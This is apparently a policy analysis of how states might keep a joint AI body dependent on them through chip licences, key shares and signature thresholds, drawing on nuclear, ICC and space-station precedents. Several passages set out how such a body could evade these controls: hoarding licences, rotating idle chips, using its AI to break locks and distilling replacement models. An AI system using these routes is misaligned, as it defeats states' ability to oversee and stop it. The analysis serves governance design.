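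Older chips would be outside any such scheme. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold each year. At that rate, if every new chip needed licences from a certain date, older chips would provide 43% of that computing power after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three, even if nobody scrapped any. By then they might be of little use for training the best models, but 8% of the world's Nvidia computing power would be far more than anyone needs to run such a model. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to keep a register of these chips and stop anyone from stockpiling them in secret data centres.

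### How long the body can run after the last signature

The length of a licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. Suppose each chip has a reliable clock and every licence lasts for a fixed period after the chip starts using it. If the body has just loaded new licences when the states stop signing, it can continue for up to

licence length × (1 + number of licences stored per chip)

This period begins when the states refuse, which may be long after the body first breaks the rules. If they take a month to notice and another week to agree to refuse, the body can keep using the chips during that time as well.

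| Licence length | Longest run after the last signature | Longest run with one stored licence | Share of a 100-day training run possible without stored licences | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 1% | 365 |
| 1 week | 7 days | 14 days | 7% | 52 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 30% | 12 |
| 3 months | 91 days | 182 days | 91% | 4 |

Petrie and Aarne use three months as an example of how long an operator could ignore new rules. In that time, the body could complete 91% of Epoch AI's hypothetical training run for a frontier model. If the body had started the run nine days before the states refused authorization, it could finish it.

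Short licences give the states more control but make accidents more expensive. An outage that kept new licences from arriving could stop the whole cluster. If the $150 billion of servers in Epoch AI's cluster lasted five years, each idle day would waste about $80 million of their cost. Petrie suggests licences valid for several days, to leave time to restore the connection or deliver new licences by another route.

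Chips also need new licences after a restart, because the allowance in each security block resets to zero when the power goes off. As with the key to the weights, the states' computers would have to approve routine requests automatically, and the states would have to notice any that were not routine.

Chips at sites cut off from outside networks are harder to authorize. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out. But in Petrie's main design, the random numbers have to leave the site before the states can sign them. He also describes blocks that count upwards instead of generating random numbers, so the authorizer could work out the next number in advance. Those would work with a one-way link, but the states would have to avoid signing too far ahead.

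The body could prepare for a refusal by saving up licences. Petrie's firmware design recommends that a chip hold several, to avoid needless interruptions. Regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. In the off-switch design, a licence works only for the number a block has just generated, but the body could build up a large allowance by loading one licence after another. The published design sets no limit on this allowance, so the states would have to add one or track how much they had granted.

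Idle chips are a less obvious reserve. Petrie's security blocks use up their allowance only when they perform operations, so a chip that is powered on but idle keeps its allowance. Suppose the states stop signing authorizations when each of the cluster's 51,000 servers has enough allowance for one day of full use. The body could run its model on 510 servers one day and another 510 the next, and continue for 100 days. On Epoch AI's figures, it could run up to 150,000 copies at once, or 15,000 if the servers ran at a tenth of the calculated speed. If it used only six servers at a time, the reserve would last more than 23 years, barring breakdowns.

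Petrie and Aarne recognise that an operator might save up usage in this way, and suggest requiring reports on how much each chip has been used. A secure clock would prevent this more reliably, because licences would then expire whether or not anyone used the chips. Without one, a host state could still wipe the allowances in Petrie's security blocks by briefly cutting the power, if it controlled the batteries and generators as well as the grid connection. Cutting the power would not erase unused firmware licences, which a chip keeps in permanent memory until they are used.

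## Who has to sign, and what happens when states disagree?

How long a body can run after states stop signing matters only if enough of them stop. Petrie and Aarne's sample code is for a guarantee processor, the device that enforces rules on an AI chip. The processor accepts a new set of rules once it has k valid signatures, each from a different signer on its list. Lowering k from nine to one would remove almost all of the states' control without changing the hardware.

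| Signatures required from nine states | Who can permit | Refusals needed to block | Chance of reaching enough states, if each is reachable 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Only all nine together | 1 | 63% |
| 6 | Any six | 4 | 99.94% |
| 5 | Any five | 5 | 99.997% |
| 1 | Any one | 9 | Almost 100% |

With nine states, the signatures required and the refusals needed to block add up to ten, so requiring one more signature means one fewer refusal is enough to block. If k of n states must sign, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, which is one too few, because with nine states and a threshold of six, three refusals still leave six states that can sign.

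A chip can't distinguish a state that refuses to sign from one whose office has lost its connection. If all nine states had to sign and each was reachable 95% of the time, more than a third of requests would fail even if no state refused, and the body would have a good argument for a lower threshold. The percentages in the table assume that the states' outages are unrelated, which would not hold in a war or a large cyberattack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no prototype of cryptographic control by several parties, and lists unresponsive signatories among the open questions.

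The states also don't need equal weight. If the founders of Intelsat for AGI held parts of the key in proportion to their equity, the US would have 52 of the 67 parts. It could then meet a two-thirds threshold alone, and dividing the key would not restrain it.

### Changing the rules and extending them

Aarne and Petrie's main proposal separates the decision to change the rules from the decision to continue under them. It is meant for a treaty covering AI chips in general, but a joint AI body could use the same arrangement. A small number of major states or blocs would be approvers, and the manufacturer would put their public keys into each guarantee processor. Smaller states could share one approver's signature.

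Every approver has to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, for example three months, and the chips then lock unless they have received a new one. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the current one. Aarne and Petrie suggest the earliest versions might last only a month, so the approvers could quickly fix any bugs.

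Requiring everyone's signature prevents one group of states from writing rules that favour it. But then even the approver most willing to take risks must consent to any new restriction, and a larger group is more likely to include a reckless approver. When each state can instead veto permission to run the chips, the most cautious state decides. So whether a veto makes the body safer depends on what happens when states disagree.

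With nine approvers, a body that wanted to carry on as before would need five of them to keep extending its current rules, but only one to block a stricter rule. The states would find it easier to stop the body altogether, which takes five refusals, than to forbid one dangerous use of its AI, which takes all nine signatures.

### Ransom and double-dealing

If there were no way to extend the rules, any approver could threaten to let every chip lock unless it got concessions for its signature. The majority extension removes this threat because the other states can carry on without the one that refuses. However, they would have to keep the old rules until that state agreed to sign.

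Aarne and Petrie worry more about a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. By refusing to sign for anyone else, it could shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept working. An extension would keep the rivals' chips running, but the rivals would still have to obey rules that the cheating state ignored, and they couldn't relax those rules to catch up without the cheating state's signature. Aarne and Petrie concede that the possibility of this disadvantage alone could make many key states reject such an agreement.

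They use a simple model of two rival blocs to estimate when cheating pays. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Breaking the agreement first is worthwhile if

V × (1 − c) × p > 1

where V is the value of winning the race that follows, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. If V is 1.5 and c is 10%, cheating pays only if p is above 74%. Restrictions built into the chips could raise p, because it would take the other side time to free its own chips. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement to verify what each side does, without restrictions in the hardware, would probably be more stable. But verification alone would not make a joint AI body dependent on its members, because they would have nothing to withhold.

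Extensions also make fraud possible. After all nine approvers sign a stricter set of rules, five of them could secretly extend the old set for use in some of their own data centres. A chip that receives the extension cannot detect that newer rules exist. Five governments friendly to a joint AI body could extend its old rules in the same way without telling the other four.

Aarne and Petrie suggest several remedies. If an extension required more signatures, more states would have to join the fraud, but the problem of ransom would return. Even with a simple majority, any two of three approvers can refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

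Chips could also prove which version they are running and block any return to an older one. A state might still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and use them under the old rules at a secret site. If every chip also needed its own operating licence, the other states could insist that nobody issue licences for the missing chips.

The remaining idea is to keep each state's signing key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two sets of rules for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

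### A restricted mode instead of a shutdown

When a permission lapses, the chips could switch to allowing only a short list of uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likens such a list to a bill of rights. It might include any computation on a cluster too small and too poorly connected to be dangerous, as well as specific workloads the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards.

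A fallback of this kind would make deadlocks less harmful. Aarne and Petrie think it would also make states more willing to give up their vetoes over new rules, because a state that lost a vote could revert to the fallback. But they doubt that a major state would accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely.

The fallback would be hard to design, because users could refuse to update it and any loophole would probably be permanent. Petrie and Aarne also consider a fallback that slows the chips down. It would give the states little leverage if it allowed too much computation, and it would be almost the same as a shutdown if it allowed too little.

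Even a modest fallback could let a joint AI body do a lot without its member states' agreement. If the fallback allowed isolated groups of six servers, enough to run a frontier model, the body could divide Epoch AI's hypothetical cluster into 8,500 groups. Restricting the fallback to approved models would help only if the body's best model was not among them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that people may not learn how dangerous a model is until long after its release, and the states could not withdraw a permanent approval. They could still refuse to let the body train a successor, which may be enough if they fear the next model more than the current one.

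### Consent and extortion

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting that each approver can stop everything. AI development could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so requiring the consent of all the major parties is arguably fair. They think such a veto would be most workable if it covered only the chips used for research and development, while the fallback kept the rest in service.

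*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested giving each party control over some aspect of how an AI system runs, to help ensure that they all continue to endorse it. In one example, two institutes give each other some control over how they use their technology. The simplest version is a computer that will not run a program until several people enter their passwords. Belfield describes a mutual veto over compute, in which the chips for a frontier training run would start only after every party cryptographically approved the work. He presents this mainly as a way to make smuggled chips useless.

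*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls control by several parties speculative and says it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. One of its objections is that everyone with a veto gains enormous power over technical progress. If all nine founders of a joint AI body had to sign, New Zealand could demand a larger share of the profits whenever a permission needed renewal, and the other founders would soon do the same.

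No chip can check why a state has refused to sign. A government may refuse because it has found a real danger or because it wants money, and in either case it may claim to be acting for safety. Some of the demands states make in exchange for signing might also be reasonable. Aarne and Petrie note that a group of states could use its leverage to obtain a fairer distribution of benefits or stricter safety measures.

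Research on international organisations offers some support for unanimity. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models an organisation that can't force its members to follow its decisions, and finds that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases. The argument would be weaker for a body whose chips enforced its decisions, though chips can't stop a dissatisfied government from leaving or seizing the building that houses them. Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, because it is hard to allow efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests.

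A lower threshold makes it harder for one state to hold the others to ransom, but it lets a large group gang up on one state. The group could slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state, or press a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on vetoes. They add that a state might accept a supermajority rule if it didn't know whether it would be the target, since the rule could also stop another country from becoming too powerful.

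Intelsat for AGI could give the US a veto without making it easier for the US to seize the weights. Suppose unlocking the weights still took six founders, but the US had to be one of them. The US would need five of its eight partners, so any four could still block it. The partners could no longer unlock the weights without the US, and the US could stop the project whenever the weights were locked.

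To protect chip owners from governments that abuse operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip, so those states would all have to agree before shutting anyone's chips down. This is a sensible protection for a company or a small country. But a joint AI body would also own chips, and it could keep running them with one founder's licence after losing the support of the other eight. If the US seized the data centres, it could sign the licences itself.

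### What the key governs in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan lets the US decide ordinary matters by vote, partly so that the project can move quickly. But using the key requires six of the nine founders, even for ordinary matters.

| Decision | Vote | Is the key needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Start training a new model | Simple majority, so the US can decide alone | No, because there are no finished weights to unlock |
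| Load a locked model for use inside the project | Simple majority, unless this counts as deployment | Yes |
| Keep running a model that is already in memory | Simple majority | No |
| Deploy a model | Two thirds of the votes and six founders | Only if the weights are still locked |
| Release a model's weights | Two thirds of the votes and six founders | Only if nobody has an unlocked copy |

The key therefore mainly governs when the project can unlock a finished model. It doesn't govern whether the project builds the model, and it has little effect on what the project does after unlocking it. The key makes little difference to deployment and release if everyone follows the rules, because the six founders who must agree can also provide the parts of the key. It would matter more under the draft treaty, which drops the requirement for six founders to agree.

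The vote and the key are most likely to conflict over routine work. The plan does not specify how often the founders would have to release the key. If the machines needed it again after every restart, any four founders could halt work that the US had approved, and the US voting majority would matter much less. If the founders released the key once and left it with the project, the US could use its majority to decide almost everything from then on.

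The original Intelsat lowered the support the US needed from other members when its governing committee was deadlocked. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the US normally needed 12.5 percentage points from other members to approve certain contracts, launches and budget items, and to choose the type of satellite for the first global system. If the committee had not decided after sixty days, the US needed 8.5. The UK had the second-largest quota but began with 8.4, so the US still needed at least one member besides the UK.

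Founders of a joint AI body could copy this rule and require fewer parts of the key after a long deadlock. That would limit how long a small group could block the project to extract concessions. But it would also favour whoever wanted to run the model, because they would only have to wait.

### Days for states, minutes for AI

Sixty days was a reasonable delay for a satellite system, but an AI model can do a great deal in much less time. At 50 tokens per second, one copy of a model produces about 60 pages in ten minutes and 26,000 pages in three days. A joint AI body might run tens of thousands of copies, so officials could read only a tiny fraction of the output.

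Leaving the servers in Epoch AI's hypothetical cluster idle for three days while the states consider a request would cost nearly $250 million. The states would also lose the model's work during that time, which might include urgent work such as defending against a cyberattack. If the servers keep running, the states save the money but let the activity under discussion continue for three more days.

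In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for a guarantee processor, Davidad suggests that the rules should be changeable about every ten minutes in an emergency. Governments could not meet that quickly, so they would have to let officials on duty, or computers, sign for them under instructions agreed in advance.

The signers would also need enough information to decide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that anyone with a vote or veto over a training run must know its relevant features, but that the parties must carefully limit what they share. It suggests that cryptographic proofs might confirm some facts about a run without revealing sensitive details. To use such proofs, officials would need to know which facts to ask about.

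States could avoid delays with standing permissions, under which their computers sign routine requests until someone tells them to stop. But this loses much of the advantage of a dead-man's switch, because the body keeps running unless someone acts. If the threshold is six of nine, four states have to notice a problem and turn off their automatic signatures before the chips stop. The arrangement is still better than a switch at the data centre, because the signing computers are on the states' own soil and the chips will stop if the body cuts itself off from them.

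The states could also make it easier to pause the body than to restart it. Petrie and Aarne's design allows different thresholds for different kinds of change. Any one founder might be able to suspend the licences for two days, after which the licences would resume unless four founders wanted a longer pause. The founders would have to limit how often each could call a pause. If every founder could call one two-day pause a month, nine of them taking turns could stop the body for 18 days out of 30.

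### Changing the signers

These thresholds may not be permanent. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can change who may sign future updates and how many signatures those updates need. If any six of the nine founders could approve such an update, they could remove the other three from the list of signers and then lower the threshold to one. A joint body with six friendly governments could use this to permanently end its dependence on the other three. But if the change required all nine signatures, a state that had come under the body's influence could block its own removal.

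Davidad would require a separate quorum for changing the quorum, and would allow updates that permanently limit what later updates can do. The founders could use such a limit to keep the threshold from ever falling below six. But if four of the nine founders left the project and nobody could replace them on the list, the remaining five could never authorize the chips again.

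## What happened when one party held the equipment and another the codes or the supply?

Nobody has yet seen one of these arrangements under strain, but in older cases one party held the equipment while another held the codes that unlocked it or a supply it needed. The most serious case arose by accident when the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

In December 1991 Ukraine gained possession of the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 smaller "tactical" weapons. On 25 December Mikhail Gorbachev resigned and handed the briefcase used to authorize nuclear strikes to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018, *Denuclearization Again?*).

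Yeltsin shared launch authority with Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics. The Soviet military had built its missile forces as a single system, with underground cables that carried orders directly from Moscow. The Kyiv Post reports that, under an agreement signed in Minsk that month, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could each veto the use of the weapons on their territory. The veto seems to have had no means of enforcement, because an order from Moscow did not have to pass through Kyiv.

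Ukraine couldn't launch the missiles, but it could obstruct US and Russian plans for them. In early 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk stopped sending tactical weapons to Russia, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying them, and ordered his defence ministry to take "administrative" control of the strategic forces. The tactical weapons had all left by May, but the missiles gave Ukraine more lasting leverage, because the US and Russia couldn't carry out START, their 1991 treaty on reducing strategic weapons, if Ukraine kept inspectors out. The US had wanted to leave Ukraine out of the treaty, but that May it agreed to make Ukraine a party. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, many missile units in Ukraine, including units with custody of warheads, took Ukrainian military oaths in mid-1993.

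Historians and officials disagree about how long Ukraine would have needed to gain full control. *Time* reported during the dispute that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to break the launch codes in six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites unnamed Western analysts who thought complete operational control would take 12 to 18 months. The Belfer Center gives no figure but thinks Ukraine could have developed what it lacked "in a relatively short time". In the Arms Control Today interview *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), Budjeryn says Ukraine could have established control "with some effort".

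None of them expected the codes to hold indefinitely, but the two estimates with numbers come from the least reliable sources. The Russian officers had an interest in making the danger seem close, and Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, was arguing that the weapons Ukraine gave up had not been useless.

Sources disagree more deeply about what Ukraine would have had if it had broken the codes. James Woolsey, soon to become director of the CIA, wrote that Ukraine's military industry could support a nuclear-armed state, according to The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*. Declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a private research group, indicate that Ukraine lacked the resources to maintain nearly 1,700 weapons, many of them on missiles near the end of their service lives. Budjeryn adds that Ukraine had no plant for making warheads, and that its intercontinental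 missiles were unsuitable for deterring a neighbour because they had ranges of 10,000 km or more.

Russia also depended on Ukraine. The Ukrainian factory Pivdenmash serviced missiles deployed in Russia, and the chief designer of the associated design bureau suggested trading this work for Russian maintenance of the warheads in Ukraine. The codes were only one of several things the two countries could withhold from each other.

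Russia also seems to have made the codes harder to replace. In May 1993 a Russian official told the US embassy in Moscow that Russia had removed the "flight codes" from all the air-launched cruise missiles at Ukrainian bases, according to a US timeline published by the National Security Archive. If this was true, Ukraine would have had to recreate missing data as well as bypass a lock.

The dispute ended in a negotiated settlement, so nobody tested the estimates. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling, and Russia agreed to supply nuclear fuel for Ukrainian power stations in return. In December the Budapest Memorandum added security assurances from Russia, the US and the UK. Budjeryn considers this a fair deal, partly because it recognised that the warheads were Ukraine's to give up.

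Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014. The signatories had promised to consult each other if problems arose, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend the resulting meeting, although he was in the same city. Ukraine had exchanged something it physically held for a promise, and had nothing left to withhold when Russia broke it. Members of a joint AI body would face the same problem if they gave up their key shares for a better treaty.

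### American weapons with NATO allies

From the late 1950s, the US stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, some of them under dual-key arrangements. With the Thor missiles in Britain, for example, a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. This gave both governments a veto, but both keys were at the missile site, so anyone who overpowered the American officer could take his key.

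Allied fighter-bombers on alert also carried American bombs. A congressional committee asked whether the US had legally "lost possession" of these weapons, according to a National Security Archive text reproduced in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit them with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The US could keep the code elsewhere.

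Documents from the National Security Archive show that American officials wanted coded locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The order covered weapons held by American forces as well as those held by allies, so American units also needed the code to fire their own weapons.

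The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. A lock that stops a thief can also stop a legitimate user if the code does not arrive in time. Short operating licences for chips involve the same trade-off.

The two dangers also call for different locks. A lone officer who has lost his mind has minutes or hours before somebody stops him, and even a fairly simple lock might hold for that long. A government that seizes a weapon can take it to a laboratory, so the lock has to hold until the US can recover the weapon, destroy it or persuade the government to return it. The earliest locks were electromechanical, and later versions stop accepting codes after several wrong attempts, which prevents guessing but doesn't stop someone from trying to dismantle the weapon.

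No ally is known to have seized an American nuclear weapon. This is only weak evidence that the locks work, because the allies relied on the US to defend them and had little reason to try. Some allies worried instead that the US might use the weapons without their consent. The Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, but a lock whose code the Americans held did not give Italy a veto.

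### Can possession overcome a code?

If Ukraine is any guide, a state that has the equipment and capable engineers needs months to get past a code, and other states have to act in that time. The US and Russia, both much stronger than Ukraine, could see roughly what it was doing, and they pressed it to disarm while offering money and fuel. The delay would have been worth much less if nobody had noticed the attempt or had anything to offer.

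Chips that need operating licences are the closest match to locked nuclear warheads. Both physically contain everything they need to work, so an engineer may be able to bypass the lock without learning the code. An engineer could also remove the nuclear material from a locked warhead and use it to build a new one. Encrypted weights are different because someone who has only the file has no physical lock to bypass.

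In another respect, weights are much harder to protect. If Ukraine had unlocked one missile, it would still have needed more work to unlock the next. A body that decrypts its weights once can copy them to every chip it has. It could also set its AI to work on the remaining locks, whereas an unlocked warhead can't help anyone break into others.

Ukraine had no such help, so estimates based on its engineers may be far too long for a body that has it. Even the shortest estimate, six months, is longer than the 100 days that Epoch AI's hypothetical cluster would take to train a frontier model. If states planned their response around a delay of several months, the body might no longer need what they had locked by the time they acted.

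### A court that lost an email account

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has its own judges, staff and case files, but relied on Microsoft for email and office software. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis.

In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (JusticeInfo, *Life under sanctions*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court. These statements could both be true if Khan lost his account while the rest of the court kept its services. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had suspended Khan's account. Microsoft said it had made the decision in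 consultation with the court and had since changed its policy. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* describes a continuing dispute over who had disconnected Khan.

The court began looking for alternatives to Microsoft's software. In November 2025 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the court had decided to replace its Microsoft office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from a German organisation backed by the German government. Microsoft said the court was still a customer, according to Vedomosti's *МУС отказался от ПО Microsoft на фоне риска введения санкций* (2025).

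The International Criminal Court's draft budget for 2027 includes more than €1 million to keep its computer systems running and move to services outside US jurisdiction, plus €140,000 for advice on the move, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). This is cheap for an international court, but the court, which has about 900 employees, will still be changing its systems more than a year and a half after Khan lost his account.

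Changing suppliers may not free the International Criminal Court from American pressure. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud company, refused new contracts with the court for fear of US sanctions, and that 28 companies asked the Dutch authorities to protect the court's suppliers. CNews took this from TASS, a Russian state news agency, which quoted an unnamed diplomat. Russia has issued arrest warrants for some of the court's officials, so the report needs confirmation. But suppliers do face a risk, because the US can impose sanctions on foreign companies that support a sanctioned organisation, as Legal 500's *U.S. Sanctions The International Criminal Court Itself* (2026) explains.

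The dispute over one prosecutor's email account also led the Dutch government, which was not a target, to reconsider its own dependence on Microsoft. The government is building its own software environment for officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*. Eight municipalities are testing it, and the first stable version is due by the end of 2027.

A sudden and nearly complete cut-off can leave no time for any of this. In August 2026 the US designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian group that hosts websites and email, as a terrorist organisation. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* reports that the group lost its internet domain, PayPal account and bank account, and announced within days that it was closing. The ICC had more money, the support of its member states and, most importantly, a warning.

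This is a problem for states that want to restrain a joint AI body. If they start by withholding something minor, as governments often prefer, the body learns which dependence to end first. The court could also find replacements more easily than a joint AI body could, because it could buy them on an open market. Its members wanted it to become independent of the US, whereas the members of a joint AI body would want it to stay dependent on them.

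### Power and propulsion on the space station

The two main partners in the International Space Station depend on each other, so either could disable the station but could not easily run it alone. The US segment provides electricity, and the Russian segment traditionally provided all the propulsion for raising the station's orbit and avoiding debris. According to a NASA document quoted by Futurism, the control centres in Houston and Moscow each command only their own segment. NASA adds that neither side's crew is trained to operate the other's segment without help on board.

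After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, made thinly veiled threats to end cooperation on the International Space Station. A Russian news agency showed an animation of the Russian modules detaching, according to Universe Today. By 28 February, NASA was looking for ways to keep the station in orbit without Russian help, although its officials saw no sign of trouble in daily work (*NASA exploring ways to keep ISS afloat without Russian help*, 2022).

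On 25 June 2022 an American cargo ship, Cygnus, fired its engine for five minutes and raised the station's orbit slightly. An earlier attempt had stopped after a few seconds, according to New Atlas. NASA had a partial substitute within four months, partly because Cygnus already existed and had gone through earlier tests. Replacing Russia altogether is much harder. New Space Economy's *How ISS Reboosts Raise Orbit and Affect Station Structure* (2026) also lists SpaceX's Dragon as an option, but still describes the Russian segment as central because the station was designed that way.

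The US had already ended another dependence on Russia, and that took longer. Until SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020, NASA's astronauts travelled on Russian Soyuz rockets at $70 million to $80 million a seat, according to *Orbiting Awkwardly*. A high price can encourage a customer to find a substitute even if the supplier makes no threats.

How quickly a party could replace its partner's contribution depended mainly on what was already available. The court could adopt existing software, and NASA could use an existing cargo ship for a small part of the job. Russia's propulsion, however, was part of the basic design, and years of political hostility did not remove the need for it. This gives some support for building dependence into a joint AI body from the start. But NASA has to launch any substitute for Russia's propulsion into orbit, whereas an AI body could start replacing a missing part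 of its model on the chips it already had.

### Do holders carry out a cut-off?

Russia never carried out its threat. In July 2022 Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, said that Russia would leave the partnership after 2024, but within weeks Russian officials said this did not mean immediately after 2024. By April 2023, Roscosmos supported continuing, according to The Space Review. Russia's segment of the station relied on American electricity, so leaving would have been difficult. Trust may also have played a part. Jim Bridenstine, a former NASA administrator, said in Physics World's *Future of the International Space Station unclear* that the partners had built up a lot of trust over the years.

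The US was more willing to act against the court, but it still did not cut off the court's software. On 9 October 2026 it extended the sanctions to the court as an institution, which generally bars Americans from doing business with it. A temporary licence allows most routine dealings, including salaries and rent, until 7 April 2027. A separate licence for email, office software and cloud services has no expiry date.

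Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown quoted by Cybernews, thinks the US wanted to avoid strengthening Europe's movement for "digital sovereignty". Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70% of the European cloud market, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told American diplomats in July to push back against talk of a "kill switch". On this reading, the US was prepared to cut off the court's money but not its software, because a software cut-off would have driven away American companies' other customers. This is one analyst's interpretation, but it fits the terms of the licences. Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* reports that Microsoft had already left voluntarily, but it relies on one defence lawyer's statement to TASS.

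Suppliers do use narrower cut-offs. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told Microsoft's employees that the company had disabled some services to one unit of Israel's defence ministry after a newspaper published allegations about the military's use of Microsoft products. Microsoft could do this and keep its business with the rest of the Israeli government. Autistici/Inventati had even less power to hurt those who cut it off.

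A threat to cut off supply can also work without being carried out. Russia threatened to cut Ukraine's oil and gas during the dispute over the warheads, and The National Interest quotes a warning that Kravchuk would lose power if Russia did so. Ukraine might have broken the launch codes in a year, but it couldn't have replaced its fuel supply before the next winter. It is uncertain how much the threat contributed to Ukraine's decision to disarm, since Budjeryn found that very few Ukrainian politicians had wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent.

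The founders of a joint AI body would have strong reasons to hesitate before withholding a key share or refusing to sign a licence. A state that did either would also lose the use of the model and its part of the income. It would have to accept these losses on evidence that the body's managers would probably dispute. The partners in the space station could wait for tensions to ease because the station was no more dangerous in 2023 than in 2022. A body with capable AI could use such a delay to prepare for its members' refusal.

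## Could the body replace what the states withhold?

A body that expects its members to withhold their shares could prepare a substitute beforehand. If it could train a second model as good as the first, or run its AI on chips that the states don't control, it would not need to break any lock.

Long and colleagues define a measure of how hard a model is to replace, which they call the excludability ratio:

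excludability ratio = compute needed to produce an equivalent model ÷ compute used to train the original

They use it to judge whether a model can stay profitable when strangers share the work of running it. States could use it to estimate how long a refusal would hold. If the original training run took 100 days on all of the body's chips, then

days to a replacement = ratio × 100 ÷ share of the chips that the body still has

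At a ratio of 1, a body with all its chips needs 100 days and a body with a tenth of them needs 1,000. If states withhold part of a split model, the ratio may be only 0.4 to 0.6, judging by the retraining experiments described earlier. The states can lengthen the wait by taking away chips, but the body can shorten it by finding other chips or a training method that needs less compute.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

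Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A joint AI body would have the same commercial reason to distil, so its members could hardly treat distillation as a sign of disloyalty. The body might own several distilled copies before any dispute began, and the states would control these only if they had locked them too.

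A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the trainer can see the teacher's probabilities, each step of training moves the student's probabilities closer to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as a sum over all positions in the text:

loss = Σ D(q, p)

Here q stands for the teacher's probabilities at one position, p stands for the student's, and D measures how far apart they are. D is usually the average of log(q/p) over the tokens the teacher might pick.

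Suppose the teacher gives three possible words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A trainer who sees only the teacher's text sees one of the three words, and can only train the student to make that word more likely. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and it is noisier than training on the probabilities themselves. But the words appear in those proportions over many samples, so a student trained on enough text still learns roughly the right probabilities.

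The states could limit what the body sees. Zhou and colleagues point out that the interface of an AI service determines whether a user can observe only text or also probabilities and other data. A program in a secure enclave could release only the model's final answers and withhold everything else, including the reasoning many models write before answering.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained an open model with 3 billion weights on solutions written by three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model's score rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training it only on questions and answers, without the reasoning, brought it to 3%. The starting score was so low that part of the gain probably came from learning how to set out an answer. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the model reached only 12% to 16% with the full solutions and 11% with just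 questions and answers. It learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full reasoning, and generally even less from answers alone.

A student can do much better on a narrow task. *StepGap* (2026) trained a student with 7 billion weights to check whether each step of an argument has evidence behind it. The teacher's outputs cost $8, and training took two hours on one H100. The student kept 87% of the teacher's score. But when it replaced the teacher as the grader for training another model, that model improved by 1.7 points, about half the 3.3 points it gained with the teacher.

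Student models also don't work exactly as their teachers do. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-weight coding model trained on records of Claude's work. The student learned all of the teacher's kinds of action but shared only about a fifth of its "tool signatures", the teacher's characteristic ways of using software tools.

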